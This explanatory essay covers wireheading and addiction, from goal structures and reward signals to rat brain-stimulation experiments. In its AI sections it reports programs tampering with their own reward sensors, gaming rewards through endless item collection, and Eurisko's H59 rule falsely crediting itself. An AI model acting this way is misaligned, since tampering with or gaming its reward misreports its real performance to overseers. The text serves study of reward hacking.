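# Wireheading and Addiction: When Pleasure-Seeking Overrides an Agent's Other Goals

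## What do wireheading, addiction and goal structure mean?

An agent is wireheading when it produces a reward signal directly, without achieving what the signal is meant to indicate. The usual example is a person or a rat with a wire in the brain, pressing a button for pleasure. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the same word for a program that sets its own score to the maximum instead of doing its task. Addiction is the closest parallel in ordinary human life. Someone with an addiction keeps taking a drug or gambling while their work and friendships suffer, and often still cares about both.

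An agent here is anything that chooses actions to pursue goals, whether a person, an animal or a computer program. Wireheading is easier to understand after looking at how an agent normally works.

### Goals and the links between them

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and a sub-goal because it expects the sub-goal to lead to something else. For example, a bridge builder wants her bridge to stand and carry traffic, and would want that even if she never felt anything about it. The bridge is one of her final goals, and seeing her friends is another. Ordering steel and getting a permit are sub-goals, because she does them only to get the bridge built.

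Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), an early book-length attempt to design a benevolent AI, describes how a sub-goal inherits its desirability from the parent goal it is expected to bring about. The sub-goal stays desirable only as long as the parent goal is desirable and the sub-goal is still expected to bring it about.

Suppose a finished bridge is worth 100 to the builder and an unfinished one is worth nothing. She has an 80% chance of finishing with the permit and no chance without it, so the permit is worth 80. If a geologist then reports bad rock under one pier and her chance of finishing drops to 30%, the permit is worth only 30, although the permit itself hasn't changed. If the city cancels the bridge, the permit is worth nothing, and a clear-headed builder immediately stops trying to get it.

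An agent's goal structure consists of its final goals, its sub-goals and the links through which value flows. It need not be a neat tree, because the agent can value one thing for several reasons. The builder, for instance, likes sleep for itself, and she also needs it to avoid mistakes on site and to be good company at dinner.

Yudkowsky treats sub-goals as a kind of stored calculation. A mind with enough computing power could do without them and judge every action directly by its expected effect on its final goals, but no real mind has that much. The builder treats the permit as worth having for months, without working out its value again each morning. This makes planning possible, but it also means that an agent can still want a sub-goal after the reason for it has gone.

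People fit this scheme only roughly because, as Yudkowsky concedes, no single level in humans is clearly the one that holds the final goals. It could be a person's declared philosophy, her emotions, or pleasure and pain. If pleasure were the builder's only final goal, the bridge and the friends would be sub-goals, and a wire in the brain would be an efficient shortcut. Using the wire looks like a failure only because she wants the bridge itself.

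### Why an indicator of success is useful

The bridge will take two years to finish and should stand for a century. The builder can't wait that long to find out whether she did today's work well. But when a weld passes inspection or two halves of a span meet where they should, she feels satisfaction the same day, which makes her a little more likely to work that way again. Her satisfaction is a reward signal, an indication of success that shapes what an agent learns or chooses.

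Reward signals can also come from outside, like a bonus or an exam mark. In reinforcement learning, a method of training AI programs by rewarding them, the signal is a number, and the program learns to act in ways that make the total as large as possible. This works even if the program feels no pleasure. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, a survey of ways a machine's reward can go wrong, Yampolskiy (2014) says he knows of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain in the human sense. A program's "pleasure" is therefore a loose term for a number rather than an experience like a person's.

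A mind could work without an automatic signal of this kind. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that trips on a banana peel while crossing a room, reasons that distraction caused the fall, and deliberately lowers the priority of whatever distracted it. Animals evolved automatic feedback long before anything could reason like that, and people still have it. It is fast, takes few resources, and works even in an animal that doesn't understand why it works.

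The builder's satisfaction is a flawed signal because it can change without her bridge getting any stronger. She can't perceive the bridge's strength, so her satisfaction responds to things that usually accompany it, such as a passed inspection or a colleague's approval. Chemicals can also change her satisfaction by acting on her brain.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes this gap as the difference between the observed reward, which the agent receives, and the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer had in mind. Its running example is a program that pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. At each step, the program's reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. As long as the count is accurate, a program that maximizes its reward also delivers diamonds.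 But the counting is itself a process in the world, which a computer performs using sensor data, and a capable enough program might find a way to interfere with it.

AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, explains wireheading more simply by imagining a counter in the agent's head that determines how satisfied the agent is. Normally the counter goes up when the agent achieves something. In wireheading, something turns the counter up directly.

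### Where the word comes from

The idea of producing pleasure by stimulating the brain directly is older than the word "wireheading". Olaf Stapledon's science fiction of the 1930s had "skullcaps" that stimulate the brain's centres to produce illusory ecstasies, according to The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021). In 1953, the psychologist James Olds found that rats with electrodes in a certain part of the brain would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate themselves, and he published the result with Peter Milner the next year. By 1963, Isaac Asimov was worrying in print about an "addiction to end all addictions".

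Larry Niven did the most of any writer to establish the image of wireheading. His novella "The Organleggers" appeared in the magazine Galaxy in January 1969 and was later retitled "Death by Ecstasy", according to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025). In the story, set in 2123, the detective Gil Hamilton is called to an apartment where an old friend sits grinning in an armchair, starved to death. In the opening pages of *Death by Ecstasy*, which AbeBooks reprints, a small black cylinder sticks out of the dead man's head and a cord runs from it to a wall socket. Niven calls the device a "droud" and its user a "current addict".

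It is less certain whether Niven also used the word "wirehead" in that story. Both Yudkowsky and The Next Web trace the term to it. But in *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, one reader reports browsing the text and finding only "current addiction", though the same reader did find "wirehead" in Niven's 1973 story "The Defenseless Dead". Another contributor remembers the term from William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959). These anonymous recollections could easily be wrong. The safest conclusion is that Niven's stories of the late 1960s and 1970s made the idea popular, and that the exact date the word was coined is uncertain.

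The image of the starving wirehead also comes partly from rumour. Many accounts of Olds's work, including those by Yampolskiy and AISafety.info, describe rats pressing the lever until they died, but The Next Web reports that no rats died in the original experiments.

The word moved from fiction into writing about AI, where it no longer implied a literal wire. In 2001, Yudkowsky defined a "wirehead AI" as one that has replaced its goal with the indicator of success. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) quotes a 2016 passage in which Amodei and colleagues said that researchers "often" called it wireheading when an agent tampered with its own reward. Their example was a board-game program interfering with the sensor that counts the score.

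Some writers use "wireheading" much more broadly. GreaterWrong's *Wireheading*, an entry in a community reference work, first defines it narrowly as electrical stimulation, then broadly as any method of producing a good feeling without what people value, such as cocaine, cigarettes or gambling. The broad definition starts to cover nearly every vice, and it becomes hard to say what a wireheaded rat and a heavy smoker share that a keen gardener lacks.

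### What makes a habit an addiction

A working definition of addiction is continued use of something despite serious harm to other things the person values. Neither the amount used nor the strength of the pleasure determines whether someone is addicted. If the builder drinks wine with her friends every Friday and looks forward to it all week, she isn't addicted. If she misses site inspections because of drinking, her friends stop calling, and she keeps drinking even though she minds all this, she probably is.

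Addiction also differs from physical dependence, in which the body reacts badly when a person stops taking a drug. A builder with a damaged back might take a prescribed painkiller that she could not quit overnight without becoming ill. If the drug lets her keep working, it serves her other goals.

The definition centers on displacement, in which one pursuit takes the time and effort that the agent's other goals need. The Next Web extends this to AI, describing both the addict and the program as stuck in a loop "where reward is sought at the cost of other goals". The parallel is useful but incomplete because a program trained on a single number may, unlike an addict, have no other goals of its own to neglect. In that case, the neglected goals are those of its designers.

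The definition counts costs only when they fall on things the person values, so it fits poorly when someone has stopped valuing them. A drinker who no longer cares about her bridge or her friends loses nothing she now values, yet she seems worse off than a drinker who still cares. A builder who gives up engineering and most of her social life to play the violin has also changed her goals, but perhaps for a reason she would have recognised beforehand, such as discovering that she loves music more. Goal corruption is a change in the goals that govern an agent's behaviour, caused by a fault rather than by a reason of that sort. Whether wireheading always counts as goal corruption is disputed. Displacement can happen without goal corruption, since the drinker who still cares has her old goals but fails to act on them.

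### Tampering, farming and enjoying

Suppose the builder's employer pays a bonus for every metre of weld that passes inspection. The bonus is a reward signal meant to indicate progress on a sound bridge. If she alters the inspection log to show more metres than she welded, she is tampering with the signal. If she instead adds hundreds of metres of perfect weld that the bridge doesn't need, the welds and inspections are all real, but she is farming, which means repeating a rewarded event in the world for its reward without tampering with the signal. If she just stops for a minute to admire a clean weld because she likes how it looks, she is enjoying her work, which is neither tampering nor farming.

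Wireheading, in the strict sense, means tampering with the reward signal instead of earning the reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), a set of software demonstrations of learning agents, includes a simple example. An agent on a grid can earn modest rewards by following the rules, or it can step on a special tile that lets it alter its own sensors. Every reward then reads as the largest number the program can safely handle, about 10 quadrillion. For a reward maximiser, an agent whose only final goal is a high reward signal, using this tile is by far the best option on the grid.

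Tampering has also arisen without anyone planning it. Eurisko, a discovery program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s, rated its own rules by how often they contributed to good results. Yampolskiy recounts that a rule arose that only looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of those that had proposed them. Its rating rose sharply, though it had contributed to no discovery.

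The best-known case of farming is from a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. In 2016 two researchers trained a program to play it, rewarding the program for picking up items along the track. It learned to skid in an endless circle, collecting items over and over, and never completed the course. The program never altered the score counter, which kept counting items as designed, though The Next Web presents the case as wireheading. The fault lay in rewarding items when the aim was to complete the course.

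A badly chosen reward and a manipulated measurement need different remedies. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of "reward hacking", which means getting reward in ways the designer did not intend. The paper argues that designers need to specify a badly chosen reward better, but if an agent can manipulate the measurement, they need a system in which the agent does not control its own reward signal. Paying the builder for completed spans instead of metres would end the surplus welding, but it would not stop the builder from forging the log.

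Researchers disagree about whether wireheading includes gaming a reward as well as tampering with it. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by using the term "reward tampering", which they define to exclude merely gaming a reward. It covers changing the rule that computes the reward and corrupting the information that the rule uses. Yampolskiy counts endless reward collecting as wireheading, along with counterfeiting money and cheating in exams. Some of his examples are clearly tampering, such as a student breaking into a school computer to change a grade. More recent experiments tend to separate wireheading from farming. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), for example, reports wireheading in both of its tasks, while farming depended on the task.

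How an agent gets its reward is a separate question from whether its other goals suffer. A person who used a pleasure electrode for ten minutes a year would be wireheading by any definition, but she might lose nothing by it. Gambling looks more like farming, since the wins are real events and nobody has tampered with the machine, yet a gambler can still lose a house. Even honest enjoyment can get in the way of other goals, as when a builder spends an hour admiring every weld and never finishes a bridge.

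Pleasure can also help hold an agent's goal structure together. If the builder goes home satisfied after a good day, she may sleep well and come back with energy for the next span. If she could get the same feeling by flicking a switch, she might stay in her armchair. So the question is when pleasure takes over an agent's goal structure and when it fits within one.

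## How can a sub-goal displace the goals it was meant to serve?

Pleasure can take over the builder's life even if what she ultimately wants stays the same. A single wrong number in how a goal passes value to its sub-goals is enough to cause this.

### The bridge and the button

The builder's permit was valuable because it could lead to a bridge, and its value was proportional to the chance that it would. In Yudkowsky's account, value usually passes along longer chains in the same way, because if C leads to B and B leads to A, then C normally leads to A.

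Predictions about what leads to a goal have exceptions because they are about categories, and some members of a category are atypical. Yudkowsky points out that most instances of C can lead to sub-goal B, and most instances of B to goal A, even though no instance of C leads to A. In that case, C should be given none of A's value, however reliably it produces B.

A pleasure button fits this description. Suppose again that a finished bridge is worth 100 to the builder. Work that brings her satisfaction leads to a finished bridge with probability 0.9, so satisfaction inherits a value of 0.9 × 100 = 90. Now someone gives her a button that produces the same satisfaction instantly but leads to a finished bridge with probability 0. The site has closed for the evening, so she can press the button, see her friends or go to sleep.

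| Evening option | Value if she recalculates | Value if she uses the stored number |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0 | 90 |
| See friends | 40 | 40 |
| Sleep | 30 | 30 |

If she recalculates, she finds that the button has a 0 probability of producing a bridge, and goes out with her friends. If she relies on the stored number, she checks only that the button produces satisfaction, and presses it. She mistakenly treats all satisfaction alike, although the 0.9 applied only to satisfaction from good work.

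She will press it tomorrow as well, because her calculation hasn't changed. An agent that always takes the highest-valued option spends no time on the second-highest. In the morning, the button and work both score 90, but only work is tiring, so she stays at home. An agent can therefore stop acting on goals it still fully values. She values the bridge, her friends and sleep as much as before but acts on none of them, and if the button broke, she would phone her friends that evening.

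The example is stark because the stored value of 90 never falls, whereas most pleasures fade with repetition. If a press were worth 90 at six o'clock and only 35 by eight, she would still see her friends.

Yudkowsky calls it a "subgoal stomp" when a sub-goal damages the goal it serves. This can happen because the agent keeps a stored value after the reason for it no longer applies, because the agent doesn't look far enough ahead, or because someone has made the indicator of success the final goal.

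### When a stored value outlives its reason

The builder's 90 was right when she stored it, because she could then feel satisfied only by building well. The button gave her another way to feel satisfied, but the 90 stayed the same. Yudkowsky treats such delays as a risk for any mind with limited computing power, since it may not be able to update every sub-goal each time the world changes. He suggests using quick rules of thumb to think up a plan, then tracing the whole path from sub-goal to final goal once before acting on it. The agent could also record the reason for each shortcut, so that it can cancel the shortcut when the reason no longer holds.

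Without such checks, an agent can act out of habit. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who asks an AI for the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 for eight weeks. One day the programmer asks at 7:13, and the AI answers "six-thirteen" because it is used to starting with "six".

An agent can also correct a wrong value when the actions based on it fail. Yudkowsky describes an AI whose goal is a loud noise, worth 100, and which has a camera, a microphone and a monitor. During a storm it observes that flashes come before thunder, and it becomes 80% confident that flashes cause noise. If they do, a flash produces noise 95% of the time, so flashing its own monitor seems to be worth 0.8 × 0.95 × 100 = 76, and each flash subtracts 1. It flashes the monitor and detects no noise, so its confidence drops to about 17%. After another silent flash its confidence is about 1%, and the expected gain from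 flashing is less than the 1 it subtracts.

He contrasts this with an "associative" agent, in which value spreads to whatever resembles or accompanies something desirable. That agent would become fond of flashes and keep flashing its monitor without noticing that no noise ever came.

The builder with the button is in a worse position than the AI in the storm. The AI learns within seconds that a flash has failed, but a bridge takes two years to build. Meanwhile, every press of the button satisfies her, so it will always seem to work if she judges it by how she feels.

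Persistence after failure isn't always a mistake. Yudkowsky considers an AI whose programmers have told it, with 98% confidence, that curiosity pays off hugely about once in a thousand tries. The AI would have to fail 6,086 times in a row before its confidence in this claim fell to 10%. For most of that time, an observer couldn't easily tell whether the AI was sensibly pursuing a rare payoff or stuck on a worthless sub-goal.

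### When the agent looks too short a way ahead

An agent can have up-to-date values and still wreck its final goal by ignoring later consequences. In a 2001 example from Yudkowsky, a user asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that was unproved at the time. The AI wants more computing power, so it turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone, including the user. More computing power does help with the proof, but the AI only wanted the proof in order to help people.

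Yudkowsky compares a sub-goal displacing the goal it serves to a larger-scale version of putting on your shoes before your socks. Such mistakes are hard to avoid because no agent can think far ahead about everything. People seem to know instinctively that dropping a refrigerator out of a third-storey window needs more thought than opening a bottle of Coke. An AI could use a rough test, such as how many grams of matter an action affects, to decide when to think harder. Yudkowsky also argues that an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice that doing so was unfriendly. This is reassuring only if friendliness is still its final goal.

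If the builder plans only one day ahead, nothing she does can finish the bridge by tomorrow. Pressing the button and doing a day's work look equally useless for the bridge, so she has to judge the day by something more immediate. The most immediate thing is her satisfaction, which the button supplies.

### When the indicator becomes the final goal

More thought would fix the first two problems, which are errors by the agent's own standards, but it wouldn't fix a wrong final goal that the designer gave the agent.

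*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how small the designer's mistake can be, using an example with only three states. In the "common" state, the agent receives no reward and mostly waits, but it sometimes reaches the "instrumental goal", which gives a reward of −1. There it can stay indefinitely or move on to the "terminal goal", which gives a large reward, after which it returns to the common state.

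Suppose the large reward is 100 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, with 100 spent waiting and one at each goal. The agent earns 100 − 1 = 99 per cycle, or about 0.97 per step, which is more than it would earn under any other policy.

Now suppose the designer wants to encourage progress and rewards the agent with 2 at the instrumental goal instead of penalizing it by 1. A full cycle appears to earn 102 in 102 steps, or 1 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal appears to earn 2 per step, so the agent stays there forever. Its true reward is then a loss of 1 at every step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, any reward above about 0.99 at the instrumental goal has the same effect, even though the reward at the terminal goal is 100.

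Marklund and colleagues trace the failure to two features of the environment. The agent can rarely revisit the states with high reward, but it can often revisit a state that is valuable only as a step towards them. The builder's life has both features, since she finishes a bridge once every few years but can feel satisfied every few minutes. But their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a more general one to future work.

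The same thing has happened in more complicated settings. Marklund and colleagues describe a program that learned the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a reward function based on human feedback. It had to use a ladder to reach a key. Getting the key ended the game, but the program could collect reward repeatedly at the top of the ladder, so it stayed there indefinitely. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a program steering a simulated bicycle got rewards for moving closer to its destination, and learned to circle it without arriving. Both are cases of farming, since neither program altered its reward signal.

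Designers keep rewarding sub-goals because it speeds up learning. A program that gets a reward only at the very end may take a long time to reach it by chance. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning warns against rewarding sub-goals because the agent may pursue them at the expense of the real goal, as in these cases. Researchers have since found ways to reward progress without changing which policy is best.

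Designers can also introduce this mistake unintentionally. Many AI systems learn what people want from their choices. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may love vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. Common methods treat each choice as a sign of immediate reward, though people also consider the future. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps with the future in mind, the learned reward can rank states purely by what they lead to. The system then treats every useful step as an end in itself.

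### Accidental and deliberate changes of goal

In the table above, the builder's final goals stay the same. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) describes four kinds of change, two accidental and two deliberate, in an agent's goals or the way it applies them.

"Motivation drift" is an accidental change in what the agent wants, as when someone learns to like mushrooms. Herd and colleagues think it happens in people because anything that predicts a reward itself becomes rewarding, which is how people learn to want money. If the builder's satisfaction stops being a sign of a good bridge and becomes something she pursues for its own sake, her motivation has drifted.

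In "representation drift", the goal stays the same, but the agent's understanding of it shifts. A person who wants to protect pets will start protecting cows if they decide that cows count as pets. The builder might gradually come to count a detailed computer model as a bridge.

"Motivation hacking" means deliberately changing one's own motivation to make it easier to satisfy, for example by getting an implant that produces constant ecstasy. In "representation hacking", the agent deliberately makes its goals seem fulfilled. An agent that values fluffy rabbits might simulate them instead of looking after real ones, and a builder might wear a headset that shows her a finished bridge. Herd and colleagues count both as wireheading.

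One way to protect against motivation drift is to fix the final goals and never let a predictor of reward become a goal. The agent would then rerun the whole chain of predictions for every decision. Herd and colleagues object that full prediction takes vastly more computing power than using learned values, and that people seem to do it for only some of their decisions. An agent that recalculated everything might be too slow to compete with one that used learned values.

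Fixed goals also work poorly when an agent learns something new. An AI that must make diamonds might misapply its definition of a diamond once it learns about quarks. People are partly protected from this because their goals are looser, which also lets their motives drift. Herd and colleagues mention a Christian who loses their faith but still thinks it worthwhile to help the poor. Helping the poor began as a sub-goal of following God's word, but few people would want this person to stop because the original reason is gone.

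So a sub-goal that survives on its own can be good, depending on the sub-goal. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which learned values that take little computation to use guide an agent's thoughts, and the agent makes a full prediction before actions such as altering its own motivation. They don't claim this settles the matter.

### Eurisko and the rule that took the credit

In Eurisko, Lenat's discovery program, a value stopped tracking what it was supposed to measure. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the program rated its concepts and rules on a scale of "Worth" from 0 to 1,000. The ratings often worked well. For example, when Eurisko designed fleets for a space-battle game, it gave one type of energy weapon an initial Worth of 500. In dozens of simulated battles, ships with enough armour proved immune to the weapon. Ships that carried it kept losing, and its Worth fell to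 100.

H59, one of the first rules that Eurisko created, credited itself with other rules' discoveries and soon had a Worth of nearly 999. Lenat's team was excited at first, and found the false credit only after watching the rule closely. When other considerations were equal, Eurisko preferred rules with a higher Worth, so false credit could lead the program to spend more time on a useless rule.

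Eurisko already had a defence against stale values. Before starting the top task on its list, it re-evaluated the reasons for doing it. If the task's rating fell below that of the next one, Eurisko put it back on the list and checked again. This would catch a task whose reason had lapsed, but it didn't protect against H59, which had falsified the record of who discovered what. Any re-evaluation that used this record would start from false information.

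The problem was hard to fix because Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, so they could have altered any ordinary safeguard too. Lenat's team eventually set up a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program couldn't modify.

Yudkowsky thinks sealing off part of the code this way would probably work for any AI in its early stages, but not for one that can eventually rewrite all of itself. He would rather the AI understood what its goal system is for, so that it regards a change like H59's as damage. An agent that saw the danger might still wirehead.

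### Do sub-goals have any power of their own?

Yudkowsky disputes the fear that a sub-goal, such as an AI's curiosity, might grow until it replaces the goal it was there to serve. Sub-goals, he writes, "do not have independent decisive power", and they can't promote or protect themselves. A higher-level process chooses the agent's actions, judging each one only by how well it is likely to fulfil the final goals. The agent therefore isn't tempted by an action that helps a sub-goal at the expense of its parent goal.

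The button example doesn't depend on sub-goals having any such power. The builder makes every choice through its own decision process, and it chooses badly because it uses 90 where it should use 0. Yudkowsky accepts that such errors happen and calls them "non-malicious mistakes". He expects an agent to make fewer of them as it becomes more intelligent, because an agent that still wants the bridge has a reason to fix whatever keeps it from building one. If he is right, this kind of displacement should be temporary.

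But the agent has to notice the mistake first. Yudkowsky says that spending time improving a plan is itself an action, which the agent will take only if it seems worthwhile. The builder could discover her error by spending an hour thinking about her life, but she would have to choose that hour over pressing a button she values at 90. So she might keep making a mistake that she would correct immediately if she looked at it. And if satisfaction has become her final goal, thinking won't help, because by her own standards she is no longer making a mistake.

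H59 fits the objection less well. Eurisko's higher-level process did choose which rules to run, as Yudkowsky says it should, but H59 could write to the records that this process relied on, so in that limited sense H59 did promote itself. Yudkowsky answers that Eurisko was searching with very little intelligence, and that a moderately mature AI would recognise such a change as bad. The objection therefore holds for an agent that can protect its records and understand what they are for.

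He doesn't extend it to people. In his view, evolution gave humans many separate drives, and the anticipation of pleasure or pain controls human decisions directly. A human sub-goal may have its own drive, and in drug addiction a stored value may remain strong long after the person knows it is mistaken.

### Are trained networks this kind of agent?

Yudkowsky was describing a design in which the final goals are explicit and sub-goals are only predictions about what leads to them. Developers of today's AI systems instead train neural networks, adjusting a huge number of internal connections until the network behaves as they want. The finished network contains no readable list of final goals, so researchers have to test whether it passes value to sub-goals in the way he describes.

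Some evidence suggests that language models partly value intermediate states as means to other outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (2025) measured how highly models rated various outcomes, including intermediate states that could lead to others. The larger the model, the more closely its ratings of intermediate states matched its ratings of the outcomes they were likely to lead to. The match disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. However, the test looked at the preferences that models express, and a model might express sensible preferences and still act on old ones.

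*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested models that were told to pursue low emissions as an instrumental goal for a first phase, and then to switch to maximising profit. The newer models consistently recognised that the goal had changed, but some seemed unable to pursue the new one effectively. In a related test that reversed the models' goal, GPT and Gemini models followed the new goal much better than standard Qwen and Claude models.

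Lack of skill may explain some of this. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cautions that an agent that keeps failing at a goal may have the goal but lack the ability to achieve it. However, lack of skill alone doesn't easily explain why results varied with what a model had been doing beforehand, which the researchers call the effect of context.

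Old values can also persist in the network itself. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to pursue objects with certain features, then retrained some of them on a different goal. The retrained agents still valued features from the first goal, even when those features played no part in the second. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more, and they learned to value the new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

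Ordinary training doesn't make a network recheck why it came to value something. Later training can change the value, but only if acting on it lowers the network's reward. Current evidence suggests that trained networks can work out what a sub-goal is worth, as Yudkowsky's agent does, but can also keep acting on a value after the reason for it has gone, as the builder does with her stored 90.

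## What happened when animals and people could stimulate their own brains?

Real versions of the builder's button have existed since the 1950s. Researchers put electrodes into the brains of rats, and doctors later did the same with patients. Some of these rats and patients could turn on the current themselves with a lever or a dial. A few neglected food or family to keep it on, but many did not. Their behavior depended heavily on where the electrode was and what they had to give up for the current.

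### Olds and Milner's lever

James Olds and Peter Milner found the effect by accident at McGill University. In a 1956 article quoted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds recalls that they were exploring a part of the midbrain that controls sleep when one electrode missed its target. The rat with this electrode could roam a large box. It received a mild shock to the brain whenever it went to one corner, and it kept returning there. The experimenter could steer it to almost any spot in the box by giving it another shock for each step in the right direction.

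In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats press a lever to stimulate their own brains. They found an extreme effect in the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain, just above the hypothalamus. Each press delivered current for the first three hours, and then the lever did nothing for 30 minutes. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that the researchers recorded the share of half-minute intervals in which a rat pressed at least once. Four rats with septal electrodes pressed in 75% to 92% of intervals with the current on and 6% to 21% with it off, according to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*.

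A rat could score 100% on this measure by pressing twice a minute, so a high score doesn't mean the rat pressed quickly. Olds wrote in 1956 that the first rat in the lever box pressed about once every five seconds, or roughly 700 times an hour. When the experimenter turned off the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

Later experiments showed that the effect depended heavily on the electrode's location. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes an early test with 76 electrodes scattered through rats' brains. Rats sought stimulation at 36 of the points, avoided it at 11 and seemed indifferent at the other 29. Once a rat was used to the box, it pressed a pedal that gave no reward about five times an hour or less. With an electrode near the front of the brain, it might press 200 times an hour, and with one at the back of the hypothalamus,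 about 5,000 times. The highest rates reached 7,000 an hour.

Some of Olds's colleagues suspected that the current just agitated the rats, which then kept hitting a big lever in a small box. To test this, he had hungry rats run a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on average on the first day and 12 on the fourth. Before that fourth-day run, they'd had no current since the day before, so they were evidently heading for something they remembered. Rats would also cross a grid that shocked their feet to get the current. In 1958, Olds judged this drive to be, in some cases, at least twice as strong as the hunger of a rat that hadn't eaten for 24 hours. In a later Caltech article, *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, he wrote that rats would tolerate four times as much shock for the current as a hungry rat would for food.

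### Did rats press until they died?

The popular story probably owes something to Olds's longest sessions, in which rats could press at any time for 48 hours. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward seemed to become satiated. One of them pressed 1,000 times in total whether it had one hour a day or 24. Even the most persistent rats slept when they were exhausted.

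Starvation is a more serious possibility. In the 1956 article, Olds describes a rat that had gone 24 hours without food and could walk down a corridor to a dish of mash. The rat received stimulation halfway along, and it always stopped there and never reached the food.

Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, tested hungry rats that could press a bar for food. *On the neural computation of utility*, Shizgal's review of research on brain stimulation, reports that when stimulation was also available, rats gave up their only chance of the day to eat. Olds describes an experiment of this kind in which rats could eat for 45 minutes a day, just long enough for a meal that kept them healthy. Once they could also press for stimulation during that time, they almost stopped eating. He says they would have starved to death if the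 experimenter hadn't stepped in.

This is the best support for the popular claim, but it depends on an unusual schedule. The rat lost a minute of stimulation for every minute it spent eating, and when the session ended it had to wait until the next day. A rat that can press around the clock doesn't face that choice. Behaviorist Book Club's *Continuous Opportunity for Reinforcing Brain Stimulation* describes a 1964 experiment by Valenstein and colleagues in which one rat had access to a lever day and night for 20 days and pressed it about 29 times a minute. The rat must have kept drinking, because no rat can survive 20 days without water.

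Even when rats have just a short daily session in which to eat or drink, only some neglect food and water for brain stimulation. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, trained 16 thirsty rats to press a lever for water in daily half-hour sessions, their only chance to drink. For four days, a second lever on the opposite wall delivered brain stimulation. They later repeated the test with food pellets when the rats were hungry. They classed a rat as depriving itself if it pressed for water or food at less than half its usual rate on all four days, with no sign of recovery. Eight rats deprived themselves of both food and water, and the other eight of neither.

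The location of the electrodes explains much of this split. Seven of the eight self-depriving rats had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a thick cable of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, and the eighth had one in a nearby area where these fibres converge. None of the other rats had an electrode in the bundle. But the self-depriving rats had also pressed faster for stimulation before the test began, and Rossi and Stutz concede that they can't fully separate the effect of location from that of reward strength.

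They tested whether the current simply took away the rats' appetite, as Routtenberg and Lindy had thought possible. They recorded when each rat stimulated itself, then gave it the same pattern of stimulation while only the food or water lever worked. The rats ate and drank about as much as usual. Apparently they had still been hungry and thirsty when they chose the current over food and water. This is displacement in the strict sense, because the rats still had the goals they neglected.

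### Why the current doesn't lose its appeal

Food becomes less rewarding as an animal fills up, but brain stimulation often doesn't. To investigate why, Shizgal and his colleagues first let rats choose between sugar solution and stimulation of the hypothalamus. The rats chose the sugar when the current was weak and the current when it was strong, as if they were comparing both on a single scale. When the choice was between current alone and current with sugar, five of six rats preferred the combination.

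Next, the researchers changed the rats' bodily needs. When a large amount of sugar solution had collected in a rat's gut, additional sugar lost much of its value and sometimes became unpleasant, but the value of stimulation fell much less or not at all. When a drug drained the rats of sodium, salt water became far more attractive, but the value of stimulation stayed the same. Shizgal concludes that the electrode acts on the brain at a stage after bodily needs have adjusted the value of a taste. The current therefore keeps a high value whatever the rat needs.

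This separation isn't complete at every site. Olds found that hunger could triple one rat's pressing rate at a particular current strength, and that male hormones changed the rate at other sites.

### What happens when stimulation gets more expensive

In most of these experiments stimulation took little effort, since one press delivered one burst. Economists would ask how much stimulation a rat still takes when each reward requires more presses. Demand is elastic if consumption falls steeply as the required number of presses rises, and inelastic if it barely falls.

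In 1981, Hursh and Natelson compared demand for food and brain stimulation in rats that could get either one only by pressing for it in the experiment. Shizgal reports that demand for food was highly inelastic, while demand for stimulation was highly elastic. As an invented example, suppose a rat earns 100 food pellets and 1,000 bursts of current a day at one press each, and then each pellet or burst starts to require ten presses. The rat might still press 900 times a day to earn 90 pellets, but press only 500 times for stimulation, half as often as before, and earn 50 bursts.

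A rat that valued stimulation above everything else would instead work harder for the current and give up food. The starvation experiments therefore show what rats choose when stimulation takes almost no effort and food is available only briefly, not that they always choose stimulation. Rats will still do some work for it, though. Olds mentions rats that pressed one pedal as many as 100 times to get access to a second one that stimulated their brains.

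Shizgal suggests that the current signals to a rat's brain how good something is, but not what it is. A rat can learn that food is available only in one place and must be earned however much work it takes, but it can't connect the current with a particular need. Green and Rachlin, in *Economic Substitutability of Electrical Brain Stimulation, Food, and Water*, found that when the relative work required by two levers changed, rats switched readily if both delivered stimulation, but were least willing to switch between food and water. According to Shizgal, their rats switched between stimulation and food or water about as easily as between two sources of stimulation.

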